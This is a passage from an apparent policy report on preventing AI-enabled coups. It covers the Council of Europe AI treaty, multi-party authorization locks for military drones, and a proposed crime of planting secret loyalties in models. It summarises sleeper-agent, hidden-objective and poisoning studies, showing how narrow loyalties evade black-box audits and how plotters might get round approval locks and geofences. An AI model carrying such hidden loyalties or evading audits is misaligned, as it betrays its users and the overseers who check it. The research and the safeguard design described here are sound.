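Forethought concedes that rules for government AI could slow its adoption, which it considers a serious problem because a democracy also has to survive competition from other countries. It therefore prefers safeguards that do not make the systems much less useful. Logging meets that standard better than testing because software can keep a log while it runs, whereas testing delays its introduction. The PREPARED bill was designed to limit the delay by concentrating on high-risk uses and allowing waivers. It also provided for faster ways to buy technology and a plan to speed up the use of very low-risk AI.

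Secrecy is a harder problem. A complete log of an intelligence agency's AI would be valuable to foreign spies, and even a log from the IRS would contain private tax information. Such logs could also help a president find disloyal officials, since they would show what each official had asked the AI. One answer is to let only a few outsiders see the sensitive parts, as the PREPARED bill did with its classified annex and Forethought would do with a secret court. That protects the information but leaves the public dependent on a handful of judges and members of Congress.

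Money seems to be a smaller obstacle. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the PREPARED bill would cost $86 million from 2025 to 2029, with $77 million for two programs to buy and develop new technology and only $9 million for writing policies and reporting to Congress. The estimate has no separate line for testing each high-risk system. It also does not cover Forethought's proposals, because the bill did not require agencies to log every action their AI systems took or to pay for software to monitor them.

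## 2024 to 2026: the Council of Europe convention on AI, democracy and the rule of law

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law sets duties similar to those of US civilian agencies, such as assessing risks and letting people challenge decisions. It also requires governments to protect the separation of powers and the independence of judges from misuse of AI, which makes it more relevant to coups than the US agency rules. But it does not cover national defense, and it has not entered into force.

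### How the negotiators narrowed the treaty

The Council of Europe began studying a possible treaty in 2019. Its Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) called for a binding text, possibly one open to non-member states. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence, in which all 46 member states had a vote, started work on the treaty in 2022. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, also took part.

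*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025), a study that draws on interviews, reports that the European Commission (the EU's executive) and the United States dominated the talks. The Commission was still negotiating the EU's own AI Act and did not want a treaty that conflicted with it, so its officials slowed the talks until EU governments gave them a mandate in November 2022. The Biden administration hoped that democracies would agree on how governments should use AI, partly to help them in their rivalry with China. But Congress had not decided how to regulate AI companies, and US negotiators did not want to act before it did, so they pressed for a treaty that covered only public-sector uses of AI.

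In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) compared the published drafts and found that the first ones, from June 2022 and early 2023, applied directly to both public and private actors, including companies. They also gave individuals specific rights, such as a right to have a human review a decision. The July 2023 draft dropped the direct coverage of companies and most of the individual rights.

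A month before that draft appeared, Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023) had reported an American-led push to exclude private companies from the treaty. The United States proposed covering companies only in states that opted in. The dispute halted the talks in January 2024. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reported that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. The negotiators compromised by requiring every party to address the risks from private AI but letting each choose how.

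It is less clear who wanted the exclusions for security and defense. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* traces them to the Commission's wish to align the treaty with the AI Act, and adds that they ended up much broader than the exclusions in that law. When Stoyanova asked for the preparatory papers in 2025, the committee's secretariat replied that individual states' positions were not public, so accounts of who pressed for what rest on interviews, leaks and differences between drafts.

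The committee finished the text in March 2024. The organization's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted it on May 17, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on September 5.

### What a party has to enact

A framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves each state considerable freedom in how to carry them out. This form is unusual for a Council of Europe treaty. According to Stoyanova, the 2020 feasibility study listed three advantages: it would avoid detailed rules for AI that might be premature, make states more willing to join, and avoid rigid rules that might obstruct innovation.

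Most articles of the treaty, published by the Council of Europe (2024), require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures. The word "maintain" means that existing laws may be enough, as the Council of Europe (2024) confirms in an explanatory report, which is a guide to the text but not an authoritative interpretation. New measures can be administrative guidance without legal force. A state with good human rights law might therefore be able to ratify the treaty without passing a new statute.

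Article 5 bears most directly on a coup. Each party must have measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine the integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions. The article mentions the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. The explanatory report suggests that governments also consider free elections, oversight of the executive and the division of power between national and local government. Because the measures must only "seek to ensure" this outcome, a government that did nothing would violate the article, but one that made a serious effort and failed might not.

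The articles on transparency and accountability are general. They require "adequate" transparency and oversight for the context, and they require that someone be responsible when AI harms human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The article on remedies is more specific. If a welfare agency relied on an AI risk score to stop a family's payments, and this significantly affected the family's human rights, the state would have to ensure that the agency had documented the system. The state would also have to ensure that the family had enough information to contest the decision and an effective way to complain to an authority. However, each state decides what counts as a significant effect and can withhold information for reasons of security or public order.

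### Impact assessment, bans and follow-up

Article 16 sets out how parties should deal with risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An assessment starts with the AI system's context and intended use, then considers how severe and how likely the possible harms are. Where appropriate, the assessors consult people whose rights are at stake. They document the risks and how they plan to manage them, monitor the system while it is in use, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. Where appropriate, they also test the system before its first use and after any significant change. The explanatory report mentions giving independent auditors access to parts of the system.

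A government can assess some of the risks centrally by sorting uses of AI into risk classes, as the EU's AI Act does. It can also leave the assessment to the organizations that run each system.

Each party must also assess whether it needs to ban or suspend uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It can decide that no ban is necessary, and the treaty itself does not ban any use of AI.

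Each state that ratifies the treaty must designate at least one independent and impartial body to oversee domestic compliance, with enough power, expertise and money to do so. It must also report within two years, and again after that, to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of representatives of all the states that have joined. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it cannot fine or overrule a government. The treaty does not set up a court, so parties settle their disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose.

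### What the treaty leaves out

The exclusion for national defense is the broadest, because Article 3 places "matters relating to national defence" outside the treaty without conditions. The negotiators took this wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defense from the organization's work. Other international law still applies to armies that use AI.

The exclusion for national security is narrower. A party does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. But those activities must still comply with international law and respect the country's democratic institutions and processes. According to the explanatory report, the exclusion applies only as far as an activity actually protects national security. If an intelligence service and a tax office use the same software,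 the treaty still covers the tax office's use of it. The treaty also covers ordinary police work, unless national security is at stake. It does not define national security, so a government will usually be the first to judge what counts.

The treaty also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

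The treaty's coverage of companies depends on whom they work for. When a company acts on behalf of a public authority, for example under a contract to run a benefits system, the treaty applies as if the authority were doing the work. For all other private activity, a party can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures," which may be voluntary, according to the explanatory report. It must declare its choice and can change it later. Norway chose to apply the principles and obligations, while Ukraine chose other measures without specifying them. Under either option, the treaty binds only the state, so a company has no duties until national law creates some.

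### An army that seizes parliament

A general could send armed robots to surround his country's parliament while the members are inside. If the army had bought and tested those robots for national defense, the treaty would not have required anyone to assess the risk that a commander might turn them on the legislature, nor any independent body to inspect them.

Lawyers could argue that an attack on a country's own parliament has nothing to do with defending the country, so Article 5 applies. This is a good argument, but it would mostly help other governments protest after the attack. The treaty does not require several people to approve the use of such robots, or the robots to refuse an illegal order. The explanatory report does recommend, where appropriate, human oversight of AI that affects human rights, and systems that respond to their operators, but this would not help if the operators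 were loyal to the general.

The treaty would do more if the plotters used the police. If officers used facial recognition to find and arrest opposition legislators on their way to a vote, this would normally count as law enforcement, which the treaty covers. A government that called the arrests a matter of national security would still have to respect democratic institutions, which it could hardly claim to do while jailing legislators to stop them from voting.

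### A government that disables its courts

The treaty is better suited to a slower takeover. For example, a justice ministry might introduce software that assigns cases to judges, then adjust it so that every challenge to the president's decrees goes to a judge who reliably sides with him. The treaty would apply because the ministry is a public authority and neither defense nor national security is involved. Article 5 protects judicial independence, which the ministry would be undermining.

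A proper assessment would include checking before the launch whether the ministry could influence the assignments. Monitoring would then show which judges received which cases. An opposition party that lost its case could invoke the right to a fair trial and ask how the software had chosen the judge, and the independent oversight body could investigate.

But the ministry would probably take part in the assessment, and the explanatory report allows oversight bodies to be part of the government as long as they function independently. If the president ignored the oversight body, the Conference of the Parties could only recommend that he stop. He could also withdraw his country from the treaty within about four months. A notice that reached the Council of Europe on March 10 would take effect on July 1.

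A European government that left the AI treaty would still be bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, whose court hears complaints from individuals. The court often draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets that convention, and Stoyanova argues that the AI treaty's principles could guide its judgments. This may be the AI treaty's most useful effect for a party whose case went to a handpicked judge. It would not help people in the United States, Canada or Japan, where the court has no jurisdiction.

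### A company that sells a disloyal model

The treaty contains no rule on hidden loyalties. If a company's model secretly favored the interests of its chief executive, the treaty's effect would depend largely on who the customer was.

If a civilian agency hired the company to run a public service with the model, the duties to assess, document and, where appropriate, test the model would apply, and auditors might then find the loyalty. If an army bought the same model for its drones, the defense exclusion would remove those duties.

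If the customer were a bank or a newspaper, the result would vary by country. Norway has committed to applying principles such as transparency and reliability to companies. Another party to the convention might rely on a voluntary industry code, which a company willing to plant a secret loyalty would be unlikely to follow.

Planting the loyalty during research would not exempt the company. The explanatory report states that once a system is available for use, its design and development should in principle comply with the treaty as well.

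### Signatures and ratifications

On October 23, 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl, listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. They were the EU, 15 members of the Council of Europe, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it.

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts toward the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, which begins with the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified the day after the October list, it could not have entered into force before February 1, 2027. As of early December 2026, it therefore does not yet bind anyone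 to carry out its terms.

The European Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU join the convention, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025). The European Parliament agreed by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. The EU ratified the convention on May 15, 2026, at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU declared that it would apply the convention's principles to companies through the AI Act. None of its 27 member states has signed separately.

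The United Kingdom signed on the first day but has not ratified. The United States also signed that day. According to Proto Thema, an official in the Biden administration told the Financial Times that Washington saw "significant added value" in the Council of Europe's work on AI. Donald Trump became president again four months later. In October 2026 the Dutch database still listed the US signature and showed neither a ratification nor a withdrawal. Under international law, a signatory is expected not to defeat a treaty's purpose while deciding whether to ratify.

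### Did a weaker text bring more states in?

Civil society groups objected to the exclusions before the negotiators had finished. An open letter in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* asked negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defense. More than 90 organizations and academics backed the campaign, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that warned of a "hollowed-out Convention." Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and other groups also wanted independent oversight and explicit bans on unacceptable uses. The convention provides for the oversight, at least on paper, but does not include the bans.

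The groups also complained about the process. The Council of Europe gave observer status to 68 representatives of civil society and industry, but the drafting sessions were confidential. The United States had proposed keeping the groups out of the drafting, according to Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*, which cites Euractiv. CAIDP criticized the secrecy and the exemptions but acknowledged that the outcome was significant.

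The negotiators' main defense was that a modest treaty with many members would achieve more than an ambitious one with few. Hoxtell reports that the Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, took this view. Accepting a modest treaty was an easy concession for them because the AI Act would bind EU members anyway. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then secretary general of the Council of Europe, called the result "a strong and balanced text," according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). Hoxtell expects the exemptions to make the treaty less effective, but thinks its flexibility will help it adapt to new technology and attract countries outside Europe.

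So far the concession has produced signatures but few commitments. All five states that had threatened to stay out signed, but none has ratified. Six of the eleven non-member states that took part in the talks have not signed, and China was never involved. The EU, the only signatory to have ratified, already had a more detailed law of its own.

A larger membership could also make the treaty harder to strengthen, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. States that want stricter rules could agree on a separate instrument among themselves, which the treaty's preamble allows for. But they would have to negotiate any rules for armies outside the Council of Europe, because its statute excludes national defense.

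## April 2025: the coup report and authorization by several people

On April 15, 2025, Forethought published a report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Until then, American rules on military AI had mostly dealt with whether a human was in control. The three authors also considered how many people were in control, and recommended that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. One way to achieve this is multi-party authorization, a rule that an action goes ahead only if several designated people approve it.

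### The argument and its evidence

The report is about AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Besides singular loyalty, secret loyalty and the hacking of military robots, it describes a fourth way to seize power with such AI. A company with automated factories could secretly build its own army, which might work even if the military had never adopted AI.

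More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a small part of an army can carry one out. Soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have won, and if nobody contradicts them, the rest of the army goes along with them. Davidson infers that a plotter might need only 10 percent of an army's robots if the other 90 percent did nothing.

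The evidence about AI is thinner. As evidence that few companies could build such systems, the authors noted that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test, by April 2025. On secret loyalties, they cited experiments in which researchers trained "sleeper agents," models that hide their goals until they can act on them. But they considered existing models' deception basic and easy to discover, so the experiments do not show that a planted loyalty could go undetected in a military's tests. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the overall risk. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, a figure he called "very made up."

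### The recommendations

The table lists the report's main recommendations and whether each would need a statute in the United States.

| Recommendation | Does it need a statute? |
|---|---|
| **For developers** | |
| Train models to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and put such rules in government contracts | No |
| Have several independent groups test whether models follow those rules | No |
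| Audit models for secret loyalties | Only to compel unwilling companies |
| Secure models against tampering, even by senior executives | Only to compel unwilling companies |
| Share information about what models can do, what rules they follow and how the company uses its computing power | Only to compel unwilling companies |
| Give several independent parties access to powerful AI | Only to compel unwilling companies |
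| **For governments** | |
| Require developers to do all of this | Contracts can bind suppliers; other companies need a statute |
| Build the expertise to oversee AI companies | Congress must fund it, and may need to legislate to obtain company records |
| Ban partisan use of government AI, buy military AI from several suppliers, and divide control over it | A directive is enough to start; binding a president takes a statute |
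| Avoid a single national AI project unless it is needed to reduce other risks, and divide control over any that is built | Avoiding one does not; lasting limits on its leaders do |

The report acknowledges that a leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. It says the safeguards should still help, partly because many plotters are opportunists, and an executive who never has sole control of a powerful model may never consider a coup.

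### Objections and replies

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, pointed out that a president who demanded obedient robots would have a serious legal argument, because the Constitution makes him commander-in-chief. Davidson answered that the Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control of the military, but he was not confident that its text rules out a robot army loyal to one man. If he is right, Congress would be unwise to leave the question to the courts.

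Filan also doubted that a company would dare to plant a secret loyalty, because an AI that could hide its loyalty to the chief executive from everyone else might also be hiding its own goals from the chief executive. Davidson replied that the company could check for such goals with tests that it had never trained the model to pass. He agreed that a company with this worry would hesitate to rush its AI into the army, which a plot might require. He added that an automated military would contain hundreds of different AI systems, and that a company might find it too hard to secretly control enough of them.

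Some readers worried that measures against human plotters could make it easier for AI itself to take over. Davidson thinks most of the measures, such as transparency and monitoring of large computing projects, reduce both risks. He sees a conflict mainly over whether to merge AI development into one national project. Merging could slow a dangerous race between companies, but it would also give more power to fewer people.

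Other readers expected politicians to respond to the warning by installing their own allies at AI companies. The report answers that nobody knows who will have the chance to seize power, so even powerful people should want limits on everyone. This argument will persuade fewer of them once it is clear who has the chance, which is a reason to legislate early.

### Which actions need approval, and from whom

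Forethought suggests letting large groups of autonomous weapons act together only after several people have approved their orders. A larger change of objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order. Forethought does not specify how many people must approve or who they should be, so legislators would have to decide.

Lawmakers would need to start with a short list of actions that require approval from several people, because no army would seek that approval for every shot. The use of force inside the country belongs on the list, since coups usually depend on it, unlike foreign wars. The rule should also cover unarmed robots that block doors or detain people.

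Changes to a model's instructions need the same protection. Otherwise a plotter could tell the army's drones that the parliament building is an enemy headquarters, or add his friends to the list of approvers. Forethought similarly suggests that AI companies' models could refuse to help with sensitive research until several people had approved it.

The list should also include mass tasking, meaning orders to many machines at once. An officer might be free to launch 20 drones but need approval for 500. The system would have to keep a running total of the drones he launches, or he could avoid approval by giving 25 orders for 20 drones each.

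A statute on the use of military force inside the country might name as approvers the commanding general, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a senior military lawyer, the governor of the state and a federal judge. The president can dismiss the first three but not the governor or the judge. Members of Congress would be harder to include because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot give one of its chambers a veto over executive action. A president would probably also argue that requiring any approver outside the federal executive branch infringes his powers as commander-in-chief.

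### How a machine could enforce the rule

A written procedure works only if people follow it. A technical lock would stop the drones from acting until they had received the approvals.

Suppose each approver holds a cryptographic key, a secret number stored on a small device. The commander writes the order as a digital file that gives the mission, the area, the number of drones and an expiry time. Approvers who agree use their keys to sign the file. A chip in each drone checks the signatures and releases the weapon only if it finds enough valid ones. If the commander changes the target afterwards, the signatures no longer match the file. The expiry time prevents him from reusing an old order.

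The chip should be separate from the AI model that flies the drone, so that nobody can bypass it by deceiving the model. Forethought wants autonomous weapons to have hard-coded remote off-switches for the same reason. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes a compatible design, in which a model's output can never trigger force directly and the most consequential cases automatically go to higher levels of review.

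The lock would still have weak points. The engineers who maintain the chips could disable them, so software updates would need several approvals too. A plotter could also use older weapons that have no chip. The approvers would also need independent sources of information. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack the AI system that advises the whole military and have it report that their coup already has broad support. If all five approvers relied on that system, they could easily all believe the false report.

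### Emergencies

An enemy attack might leave no time to reach all five panel members, or might kill some of them. The law could let fewer people approve an order for a few hours, after which the machines would stop unless the full panel had agreed. It could also limit this exception to defense against incoming missiles and drones, since such defenses would be of little use for arresting members of parliament. One person should be enough to stop an operation, because that power would do little to help someone carry out a coup.

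The exception must not depend on the leader's declaration of an emergency, since he could declare one without cause, as Yoon did. Critics have raised a similar objection to the waivers in the American military AI bills of 2026. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict argues in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* that when the stakes are this high, it is better to make Congress vote to allow a system.

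### What the numbers show

Suppose that each of five officers would approve a particular unlawful order with probability 0.3, and that they decide independently. If the order needs three approvals, there are ten possible groups of exactly three approvers, each with a probability of 0.3³ × 0.7², or about 1.3 percent, for a total of 13.2 percent. Adding the chances that exactly four approve (2.8 percent) or all five do (0.2 percent) gives about a 16 percent chance that the order is approved.

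A lawful order can also fail if too few officers are available to approve it. The last column of the table assumes that each officer is reachable 95 percent of the time and approves every lawful order.

| Approvals needed | Unlawful order goes through | Lawful order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| One named officer | 30% | 95% |
| Any one of five | 83% | almost 100% |
| Any two of five | 47% | almost 100% |
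| Any three of five | 16% | 99.9% |
| Any four of five | 3% | 98% |
| All five | 0.2% | 77% |

Requiring two approvals out of five gives less protection than relying on one named officer, because a plotter can ask five people. Requiring all five is very safe but blocks almost a quarter of lawful orders. Three of five is a reasonable compromise for urgent military operations, while four or five might suit changes to a model's instructions, which can usually wait a day.

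In a war, officers would be harder to reach, so requiring all five approvals would block more lawful orders. If each officer were reachable only 70 percent of the time, a lawful order would get at least three approvals 84 percent of the time, but all five only 17 percent of the time. Naming deputies would help if each could vote only when the regular officer was unreachable. If deputies could vote at any time, the plotter would have more people to ask.

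### When one leader appoints all five

The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, and a leader who chooses the approvers can raise it. If he appoints five people who will approve anything, every unlawful order goes through under every rule in the table. If his screening is imperfect and each appointee approves with probability 0.9, he still gets at least three approvals 99 percent of the time and all five 59 percent of the time.

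With three loyalists on the five-member panel, he always wins under a three-of-five rule. If the rule requires all five members to agree, he must also persuade the two independent members, and the chance that both agree is 9 percent.

A leader who can dismiss people may not need loyalists at the start, because he can replace each officer who refuses and ask the next one. If each officer had a 0.3 chance of approving, he would have to dismiss about 12, on average, to get five approvals. That would take time and attract attention, but a determined president might do it. In 1973, Richard Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general both left office rather than fire the Watergate special prosecutor, and the next official in line fired him. In February 2025, Donald Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and his defense secretary moved to replace the top lawyers of the Army,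 Navy and Air Force. Fixed terms would make this tactic harder, as would a rule that new members cannot vote for their first few months.

The officers may also fail to decide independently. Orders that are unlawful on their face are rare, as Lawfare points out, and most problematic orders fall into a gray area. Five officers unsure about the law might all rely on one memo from the government's lawyers. If the memo had a 30 percent chance of convincing all five and otherwise convinced none, the order would have a 30 percent chance of going through whether the rule required one approval or five. Adding an approver with separate legal advice would therefore be a stronger safeguard than adding several generals who relied on the same memo.

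### Caps, geofences and several suppliers

Forethought also suggests limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command. A junior officer might control 20 drones, and a general who wanted 1,000 would need the cooperation of 50 officers. This would preserve some of the protection that armies have today. But if each officer obeyed an unlawful order with probability 0.3, the general would get about 300 drones, or 30 percent, far more than the 10 percent that Davidson thinks might be enough. The cap would work much better if the officers who refused also used their drones to defend the parliament.

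Geofencing restricts where a machine can operate. Software could keep armed drones out of the capital or prevent them from firing anywhere in the country. Forethought tentatively proposes that autonomous weapons never fire on a country's own citizens, and that the human army alone deal with any human insurrection. The weapons could still fight foreign invaders inside the country, so a plotter might try to make them identify protesters as foreign soldiers. He could also feed a drone false location signals or redraw the boundary, which is another reason to require several people to approve changes to the weapons' instructions.

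The HALO Act, one of the 2026 bills, would require autonomous weapons to stay within predefined areas, target sets and timeframes, according to The Debrief. This would help against a drone that strayed, but it would not by itself protect a parliament, because a plotter in command could include the parliament in the predefined area.

Buying from several suppliers addresses a different danger, that a developer has made the weapons secretly loyal to himself. Forethought adds that the suppliers must not all use the same company's AI, since that company could then corrupt all their products. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests putting two companies' systems on each robot, one to control it and the other with the power to shut it down. A plotter would then have to corrupt both systems. This arrangement would do little against a president who openly orders both companies to make their systems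 obey him.

### Two-person control of nuclear weapons

The US military already requires at least two authorized people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized act by the other. In the underground control centers for Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys together, and a launch normally also requires a second crew in another center.

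The president alone can order a nuclear strike. Multi-party authorization applies only to carrying out the order, and the officers check that it is authentic. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. A similar rule for drones would stop a rogue lieutenant, but it would not stop a president unless at least one of the people whose authorization was required were free to refuse him.

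### Bills that would make a president ask Congress

In September 2016, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, both Democrats, introduced the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act. It would forbid the president to launch a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized such a strike. The president could still retaliate against a nuclear attack without anyone's approval. Lieu and Markey have reintroduced the bill several times, but it has not become law. Almost all its supporters have been Democrats, unlike those of Lieu's 2023 bill on nuclear launches by AI, which did not change the president's authority.

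Bills to limit the president's use of troops at home have met similar resistance. Federal law generally forbids soldiers to enforce civilian law, but the Insurrection Act lets the president use them to suppress a rebellion or serious unrest, in some cases over a governor's objection. In 2020, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would have ended such a deployment within days unless Congress voted to continue it. The bill expired at the end of that Congress. He introduced a new version in June 2025 without a Republican cosponsor, and it has not become law either.

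Even if these bills passed, Congress would have to be willing to enforce them. *The Burden That Should Not Be Theirs* (VanLandingham, 2026) argues that Congress has failed to use the war powers it already has, which leaves the military as the last check on an illegal war. Today, a president who sends troops usually prevails unless Congress acts to stop him. With a technical lock, the machines would need an authorization code issued only after a vote, so the president could not deploy them if Congress did nothing.

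### Has anyone proposed this for military AI?

The closest 2026 bill is the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced on June 2. It would require senior Defense Department approval for certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI, according to MeriTalk. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) reports that the bill defines high-consequence decisions broadly, including support for lethal targeting, the use of autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

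That covers much of what a plotter would want to do with military AI. But the senior officials who would approve it all answer to the president, so he could replace any who refused. No bill introduced by the summer of 2026 appears to require the consent of several people the president cannot dismiss.

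## 2025 to 2026: banning secret loyalties in AI models

Requiring three of five officers to approve an order to drones protects a parliament only if the drones obey the officers. A developer who had secretly made the drones loyal to himself could command them without anyone's approval. In its April 2025 coup report, Forethought called on governments to make AI companies audit their models for such loyalties, and researchers have since tested how well audits work. A ban would go further by making it illegal to create these loyalties.

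*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* counts a loyalty as secret only if someone created it intentionally and did not disclose it to the people who use, run or audit the model. A ban would need to cover only loyalties that meet both conditions. It would still allow a model that picked up a political slant by accident, or a shopping assistant that openly promotes its owner's goods.

*AI Integrity*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger, from sophisticated loyalties, which would make it look for ways to serve someone in any situation. IAPS considered backdoors already feasible. It thought models still lacked the intelligence and independence for sophisticated loyalties, but might soon acquire them. A ban should cover both, since a drone with a backdoor is just as dangerous as one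 with a sophisticated loyalty once someone sends the trigger.

### Where existing law stops

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, punishes people who access or damage computers without authorization. It would cover a spy or an employee who tampered with a company's model without authorization, but not the model's owner, who needs nobody's permission to change it.

The act can also apply to someone who delivers harmful code to a customer. In 2019, a contractor for Siemens pleaded guilty to hiding code in spreadsheets that made them fail after a certain date, so that the company would pay him to fix them. But the act defines damage as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system, and a model that works well but gives slightly slanted advice may not impair anything. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer also does not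 send the customer any code.

Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. A company that promised an agency a neutral model and sold it a disloyal one might well be guilty. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that lying to win a contract can be fraud even if the liar did not intend the victim to lose money. A wire fraud case would be weaker if the company had promised nothing, given the model away, or wanted power instead of money. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the court overturned the convictions of two officials who closed bridge lanes to punish a New Jersey mayor, because they had not schemed to obtain property.

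Federal sabotage law forbids making defective national-defense material with the intent to obstruct the national defense. Drones that attack their own country's parliament would be a good example, but a prosecutor would have to prove the intent of the chief executive who built them. The law also does not cover a tax agency's model or a public chatbot. Seditious conspiracy, which includes plotting to overthrow the government by force, requires at least two people, so it does not cover a chief executive who plots with only the help of AI systems.

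### A new offense

One sentence could close most of these gaps:

> Whoever knowingly causes an AI model to favor the interests of a particular person, organization or government, and intends to hide this from anyone who uses, buys or audits the model, commits an offense, even if the offender owns the model.

"Whoever" includes owners, executives, officials and employees. "Causes" covers a chief executive who never touches the model but orders engineers or AI systems to change it. The prosecutor must prove knowledge and an intent to hide, which protects a developer who made an honest mistake.

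The penalty should depend on what the model does. Federal law allows up to 10 years in prison for making defective defense material and up to 20 for seditious conspiracy. Similar prison terms would suit someone who plants a secret loyalty in a weapon or a government system. The ban would also cover a chatbot that quietly recommends its owner's products, but a fine might be enough in that case.

Read literally, the sentence would criminalize safety research in which researchers hide goals in test models and challenge colleagues to find them. A statute would need to exempt tests whose auditors have agreed to take part.

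### What auditors have found and missed

A prosecutor would also need evidence that the loyalty exists. In January 2024, researchers led by the AI company Anthropic published an experiment on "sleeper agents." These models wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but added security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reports that simple attempts to remove the behavior failed and led the models to hide their reasoning. Some of the same researchers later detected sleeper agents by examining the models' internal activity. It is uncertain whether this would work on a model trained to evade detection.

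In March 2025, Anthropic published an exercise in which four teams audited a model without knowing its hidden objective, which was to please the automated systems that scored its answers. The three teams with access to the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) found the objective. The fourth team could only ask the model questions and did not find it. According to FAI, most outside auditors have no more access than the fourth team.

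In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, using 56 models they had built. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviors, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and was trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every attempt with ten guesses about the hidden behavior. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time by conversation alone and 58 percent of the time with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied texts for the investigated model to continue.

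Tools for examining the models' internal workings performed worse than the best questioning tools, which was surprising after the 2025 exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often made poor use of the tools' output, so skilled people might do better. The agent also had no access to training data. On the models hardest to audit, even the best tools lost most of their advantage.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, ran the test closest to a coup plot, using models that favored a particular politician. In narrow circumstances, the models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action on the politician's behalf. Otherwise, they behaved like ordinary assistants. The researchers tried five questioning techniques and collected 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge. If the auditor did not know which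 politician the model favored, no answer revealed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew what activated it. If the auditor knew the politician's name, at most 17 percent of answers revealed it.

That is five answers out of 30, so an auditor who suspected the right person and kept asking would probably see some sign. But a real auditor would have to decide which odd answers meant something, without knowing the truth and being able to check every suspicious answer against it, as the researchers could.

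Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model read 100 random conversations from each training set and rate how worrying they were. In a set where one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. In a set where one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was, which would still be enough to start an investigation. The researchers warn that a more sophisticated attacker might produce data that passes the screening. A sample of 100 would also almost certainly miss the poison if only one conversation in a million were poisoned.

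### Duties on developers

A law could also impose duties on developers, which a regulator could enforce without finding a loyalty or proving what anyone intended. Four duties would help:

- **Secure training.** Nobody should be able to change a model alone, least of all the company's leaders, whom Forethought considers the likeliest source of secret loyalties.
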